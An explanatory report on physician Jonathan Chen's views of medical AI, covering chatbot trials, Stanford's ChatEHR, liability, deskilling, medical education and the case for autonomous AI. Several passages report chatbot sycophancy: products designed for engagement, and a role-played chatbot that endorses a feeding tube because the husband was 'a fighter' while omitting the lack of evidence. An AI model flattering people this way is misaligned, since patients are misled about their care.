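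Unlike a drug, a chatbot may be replaced by a newer model during its trial. Chen told JAMA+ AI that one of his group's papers on ChatGPT was still under review when GPT-4 came out, and the editors asked the group to redo the study. By the end of a two-year trial, few people will usually still be using the model it tested. This is a reason to use automated benchmarks, which researchers can rerun on every new model, and to keep studying systems once doctors use them.

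A more serious objection is that waiting also kills patients. Wu and colleagues raise it themselves, asking "compared with what?" Many patients can't get a specialist's advice, and the high score for doing nothing shows that delay can be dangerous.

But the alternative to a chatbot is rarely no care at all, because a patient waiting for a specialist usually has a primary care doctor. The December version included a fairer comparison, in which ten internists worked through 30 of the cases using conventional resources. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. Withholding the best model might therefore harm some patients, and releasing the weakest one probably would too. Telling them apart requires testing, and a benchmark of written cases delays a release very little. It is harder to justify waiting for the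 later, slower trials.

Hospitals can also gather evidence while they use a system. In Kenya, the clinic operator Penda Health and OpenAI introduced a program that reviews urgent care visits in the background. According to the story on the *State of Clinical AI* report, the program reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients. This is much closer to the evidence Chen wants than a vignette study is, though fewer errors do not guarantee healthier patients.

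### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford itself opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025 without waiting for proof that patients benefit. By July 2026, the system had more than 3,400 active users and had handled over 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

foundercoho calls Chen a co-creator of ChatEHR, which probably overstates his part. Stanford University's *AI lets clinicians ‘chat’ with medical records* (2025) names Nigam Shah, the hospital system's chief data scientist, as the leader of the team. It quotes Chen as a hospital doctor who could use the tool. Patients who transfer to Stanford can arrive with hundreds of pages of records, and Chen said a relevant summary would make that process smoother. He is also one of 57 authors of the technical report by Shah and colleagues.

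The team tested ChatEHR in stages. In one early pilot, doctors judged two-thirds of its clinic-visit summaries usable, but in another, nurses could use only one in eight of its shift summaries. A pilot of the chat window grew from 15 users to about 150. Before the wider release, the team checked 447 summaries and found an average of 2.49 errors per summary, close to the rate found later. New users had to watch a video with instructions to verify the output before relying on it.

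These checks fall short of the sequence Chen describes. Shah and colleagues had no comparison group and did not quantify benefit to patients. They estimated time saved by assuming that each question spares a clinician ten minutes of searching. They also acknowledge the risk of automation bias, in which people who get used to AI summaries may stop verifying them. They recommend tracking whether users open the source documents and plan to add citations that link each fact to its place in the record.

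The error count is also limited because it includes statements in a summary that the record doesn't support, but not important facts that the summary leaves out. In NOHARM's results, omission was the more dangerous failure in medical advice, and it could be in summaries too. People also miss things. Chen described a case from his wife's work as a pathologist, in which a person had searched a patient's records for a past blood cancer and found none. A prototype AI tool found a nine-month-old note that changed the interpretation.

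Starting with records is still defensible. Shah told Stanford University that ChatEHR is for gathering information, not giving medical advice, and that clinicians make all the decisions. A doctor can compare a summary with the chart, which is easier than judging whether a treatment plan is complete. Chen is more cautious about agents, which might check a patient's potassium and order replacement potassium. He told JAMA+ AI in late 2025 that such systems did not yet work well enough for medical care, and that the obstacles were governance, safety and reliability more than technology.

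### Disclaimers, liability and regulation

Chen has little faith in disclaimers. Some companies say their chatbots are not for medical advice. In the Stanford Department of Medicine interview, he responded "give me a break", because people use them for that. He told JAMA+ AI that a growing number of chatbots no longer show the warning, since nobody pays attention to it.

Chen thinks disclaimers leave it unclear who is responsible when someone follows bad advice. Some companies let only clinicians use their chatbots, and he suspects liability is part of the reason. OpenEvidence, for instance, requires an American health provider's identification number. A clinician can catch errors and take responsibility for the decision, but the automation bias Chen describes makes that protection weaker than it looks. Patients who consult a general chatbot on their own don't have that protection. Chen has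 not set out a rule for dividing the blame, though his surprise that nobody has brought a class action suggests he thinks technology companies are vulnerable to lawsuits.

Chen's views on regulation are less clear. In foundercoho's summary, he explains why AI regulation is "probably hopeless as written" and why that might be fine, but the wording is the host's. The papers and reports he has helped write are more favorable to regulation. Wu and colleagues want strong government support for safety benchmarks and suggest that automated safety audits could become a standard part of clearing decision support software. According to the story on the *State of Clinical AI* report, the FDA is loosening its oversight of some of that software, which leaves developers and hospitals more responsible for safety. Chen is wary of leaving safety to developers. He told JAMA+ AI that chatbot companies design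 their products to be engaging, and that people in health care should decide how medicine uses them.

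## Which skills does Chen think doctors must keep?

Chen thinks doctors can leave much of medicine's factual detail to AI, but must still be able to judge its advice. "Let the AI remember everything, who cares," he said in the Stanford Department of Medicine interview. He added that people can't judge something if they have never learned the underlying knowledge. Doctors who will use AI throughout their careers therefore still have to learn a good deal of medicine without it.

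Chen thinks judgment matters more than it used to because polished writing is no longer a sign that the content is reliable. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a patient has heart failure and gets an eloquent yes has to notice that the patient's fever and cough fit pneumonia better, which takes knowledge of both diseases. Chen thinks people acquire such knowledge by struggling with problems themselves, so a tool that solves the problems for them can keep them from learning.

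Doctors describe their own use of chatbots in similar terms. *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026), which Chen co-authored, reports interviews with 22 generalist physicians who had just worked through three mock cases with ChatGPT-4. The physicians used their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of the chatbot's answer were relevant, an approach the researchers called "physician as filter". How far they trusted the answer depended on what they already knew.

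These interviews record what doctors think they do. In the trials, doctors often filtered poorly, leaving out good recommendations and accepting bad ones. Their filtering is also likely to be worst where they know least, which is where a chatbot could help most.

### Homework and exams

Chen's evidence that AI can get in the way of learning comes from teaching. He said some of Stanford's medical student classes were "killing it" on their medical reasoning homework but did much worse on closed-book exams than earlier classes had. He thought it was obvious that the students had used AI to do the homework and never learned the material.

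This is an anecdote. Chen did not report the scores, how many students there were, or how he knew which of them had used AI. A harder exam could also have lowered the scores, though it would not explain the excellent homework.

Chen does not think banning students from using AI would help. Stanford University's default rule is that students may not use AI unless their instructor allows it, and the first draft of Stanford Medicine's policy had the same rule. According to foundercoho, Chen fought that draft hard. He argued that nobody can enforce such a rule on students working at home, and that it is unfair to honest students because the honor code requires them to obey it while they know their classmates are breaking it.

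Chen and his colleagues have moved toward treating homework as ungraded practice and relying on closed-book exams. They also want the core curriculum to cover principles that will hold whatever tools come along, such as patient privacy and weighing a treatment's risks against its benefits.

Ungraded homework gives students less reason to pass off a chatbot's work as their own. But it doesn't make them do the work, and a student who skips it may not discover what they haven't learned until the exam. Short closed-book quizzes during the course would reveal this sooner.

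Chen wants students to use AI as a tutor. A chatbot that quizzes students still leaves them to come up with the answers. He said one of the best talks at Stanford's first symposium on AI in medical education came from a first-year student who had found tools that helped her make flashcards and practice interviewing patients. He also learned from his own doctoral software that a program that could do organic chemistry homework could teach students how to do it.

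The principle Chen likes best, which comes from other schools' policies, is that students may use AI for a task once they have shown they can do it on their own. He admits that this is hard to enforce, and he has no solution for one of the most important cases, the notes trainees write about their patients.

Many doctors now use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. The note normally includes a plan for the patient's care, and trainees who write the plan themselves have to decide what to do. Chen asked how trainees will ever learn this "if AI always does it for them". But he also expects most doctors to use scribes within five years, so a hospital that kept scribes from trainees would be withholding a tool their supervisors use every day.

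Reading old records raises the same problem. Hospitals often give that job to medical students first, and it is also one of the jobs Chen most wants AI to take over.

A hospital could require trainees to write a certain number of good notes unaided before giving them a scribe. But trainees who met this requirement could still lose the skill later.

### Do doctors lose skills they already have?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors performed without AI after those doctors had begun using such a system.

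Before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. But the researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

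A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report it in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it.

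The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. Adjusted for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first, so the AI had no lasting effect on their performance.

The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while the doctors were still using AI with other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it once the doctors no longer had AI. Doctors might search less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. By then the group had also gained well over a year of practice, which could have hidden some decline.

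Chen worries most about students who never learn to reason without AI, and neither study addresses this. The doctors in these studies had learned to spot polyps before they got AI, and spotting a polyp is a visual skill, quite different from working out a diagnosis. Chen's evidence about students is still the homework story.

### Competence, communication and character

Chen's view is that even if AI reasons better than doctors, doctors will still be needed for their competence, communication and character. The fullest account of this view is in foundercoho's summary, so some of the wording is the host's. According to the summary, a perspective article by Chen was "coming soon", but he does not appear to have published it yet.

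Chen uses "competence" to mean judgment, because he expects chatbots to surpass doctors in raw knowledge. Judgment includes a sense, gained from experience, of which risks are worth taking. For example, a doctor can use statistics to estimate how likely a lump in the lung is to be cancer, but not to learn whether a particular patient would rather live with the uncertainty than have a biopsy.

Communication includes influence, the ability to move someone toward what is good for them. Chen thinks a robot can simulate empathy, so he puts less weight on empathy alone than NEJM AI does. In describing its interview with him, the journal suggests that empathy may become the most valuable clinical skill.

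Character is the willingness to tell patients what they don't want to hear. Chen thinks chatbots are weak at this because companies design them to keep people coming back. Sycophancy is a serious fault in an adviser when a patient wants a treatment that won't help.

Chen's experience suggests that AI can already do part of the communicating. In his Stanford Medicine essay *Who's training whom?*, he describes trying to make ChatGPT fail soon after it became popular. He told it he was thinking of killing himself, and asked what story would get a doctor to give him more opioids. The chatbot responded to alarming statements with support and mostly did not give dubious medical advice.

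Chen then re-enacted a conversation he had recently had as a doctor. A woman was deciding whether her husband, who had advancing dementia and was choking on his food, should have a feeding tube. Chen played the wife and asked the chatbot to play the clinician.

When the "wife" feared that relatives would blame her for not doing everything, the chatbot replied that doing everything isn't always the same as doing what is best, and told her to think about what her husband would have wanted. Chen was unsettled to realize that the chatbot was starting to counsel better than he had.

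This was one conversation with no real relative involved, and Chen was the only judge. The chatbot also did less well on influence and character than on empathy. Chen had advised the real wife against a feeding tube because nobody has shown that it helps people with dementia live longer. The chatbot warned of infections and restraints, but none of the replies Chen quotes mentions this lack of evidence.

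When the "wife" said her husband had always been a fighter, the chatbot agreed that this might be a reason to go ahead with the tube. That could be respect for the family's values or sycophancy. A doctor with character, in Chen's sense, would also have told her that the tube was unlikely to give him more time.

Chen concluded that doctors should use chatbots to rehearse. *Can AI Deliver Compassion?* (Handler, 2024) lists Chen's tips for clinicians, including the reminder that humans "do not have a monopoly on empathy". *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026) reports that he still practices conversations about feeding tubes with a chatbot, taking each role in turn, and feels uncomfortable doing it.

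He has also become less relaxed about what AI means for doctors. In the essay, he said he was not worried about computers taking his job, because far more patients need care than doctors can see. In 2026, he told Kolata that AI programs were becoming "existentially threatening" to doctors' identity and purpose. He added that many doctors he works with, like him, now have to consider at what point they should step aside and "let a computer take over".

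Chen's advice to patients has been more conservative. After the trial of treatment decisions, he told Armitage that patients should not "skip the doctor and go straight to chatbots". He said everyone has to learn to tell good information from bad, but by his own argument that takes knowledge most patients don't have. The advice not to skip the doctor is also little use to someone who can't get an appointment, and Chen acknowledges in his essay that some clinics have waiting lists of several months.

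### The case for AI without doctors

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors question whether doctors should be judging AI's advice at all. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, they argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI, in cognitive work such as taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work on its own by 2030.

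*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes an important part of their evidence, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person made them worse when the AI was better. The 2024 diagnosis trial fits this pattern, since GPT-4 alone scored well above the doctors who used it.

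Chen treats deskilling as a reason to train doctors more carefully. Emanuel and colleagues instead expect it to widen the gap between doctors and AI, because AI keeps improving while doctors who depend on it get worse.

Two of the co-authors have money at stake. Advisory Board (2026) identifies Neal Khosla as the chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company. Vinod Khosla, the investor who doubted the value of human oncologists in 2017, has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. But some of the best evidence for their position comes from researchers including Chen.

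Chen is a senior author on *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), which *Science* published in April 2026. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which were the AI's.

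At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model's list included the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. By admission, the gap had narrowed, with the model at 82% and the physicians at 79% and 70%.

An early version of o1 had a much bigger lead on the vignettes from the treatment trial. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 41% for doctors using GPT-4. Those doctors scored about as well as GPT-4 alone, but Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether doctors could match o1.

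In their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues called the model's abilities "superhuman", a word they dropped from the title of the *Science* paper. Newer models have since overtaken o1, so its remaining errors matter less than what the test left out. The model gave second opinions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that this is not real-time decision-making or managing patients. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and where to send patients before anyone knows the diagnosis.

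The model also worked from text that clinicians had already written. The neurologist Lee Schwamm gave Kolata the example of a patient who says an arm went "dead". The arm could be numb or weak, and someone has to find out which. Emanuel and colleagues believe AI can do this too, but nearly all the studies they rely on used vignettes or simulated patients.

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, responded to the *JAMA* article in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), where he doubted that "simply performing a diagnostic test" counts as practicing medicine. Even if he is right, patients might still do better with the AI.

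The physician Sumant Ranji gives a more persuasive reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that better performance on separate tasks does not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. However, the LLM in that trial supported clinicians, so the result is no more evidence about AI alone than about the partnership Chen favors.

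If Emanuel and colleagues are right, Chen's case for having a doctor judge each piece of AI advice largely fails for these cognitive tasks, because a doctor who overrules an AI that diagnoses better will usually make the answer worse. Which risks are worth taking would still depend on the patient's values, but an AI could ask about those too.

Chen's case for learning medicine without AI holds up better, though it may apply to fewer people. Someone has to establish that the AI is better and keep checking as it changes. Brodeur and colleagues needed physicians to grade the diagnoses, and NOHARM needed them to rate thousands of possible actions. Axios reports that the FDA is considering whether to assess generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. Examiners who had learned all their medicine from the AI would have trouble finding its mistakes.

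Today's students will probably need the knowledge anyway. An American who starts medical school in 2026 will normally graduate in 2030, and Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready for only some of the work by then. Rules on payment, regulation and liability are still based on human supervision, and physical procedures will need clinicians for longer.

Their evidence affects Chen's point about character least, because an accurate chatbot can still be sycophantic. But developers could train a chatbot to be blunter, and doctors also avoid hard conversations. In the real feeding tube case, an earlier team had already scheduled the procedure. Chen wondered whether the doctor taking over the next day would have the stamina to keep talking with the wife, or would just let the procedure go ahead.
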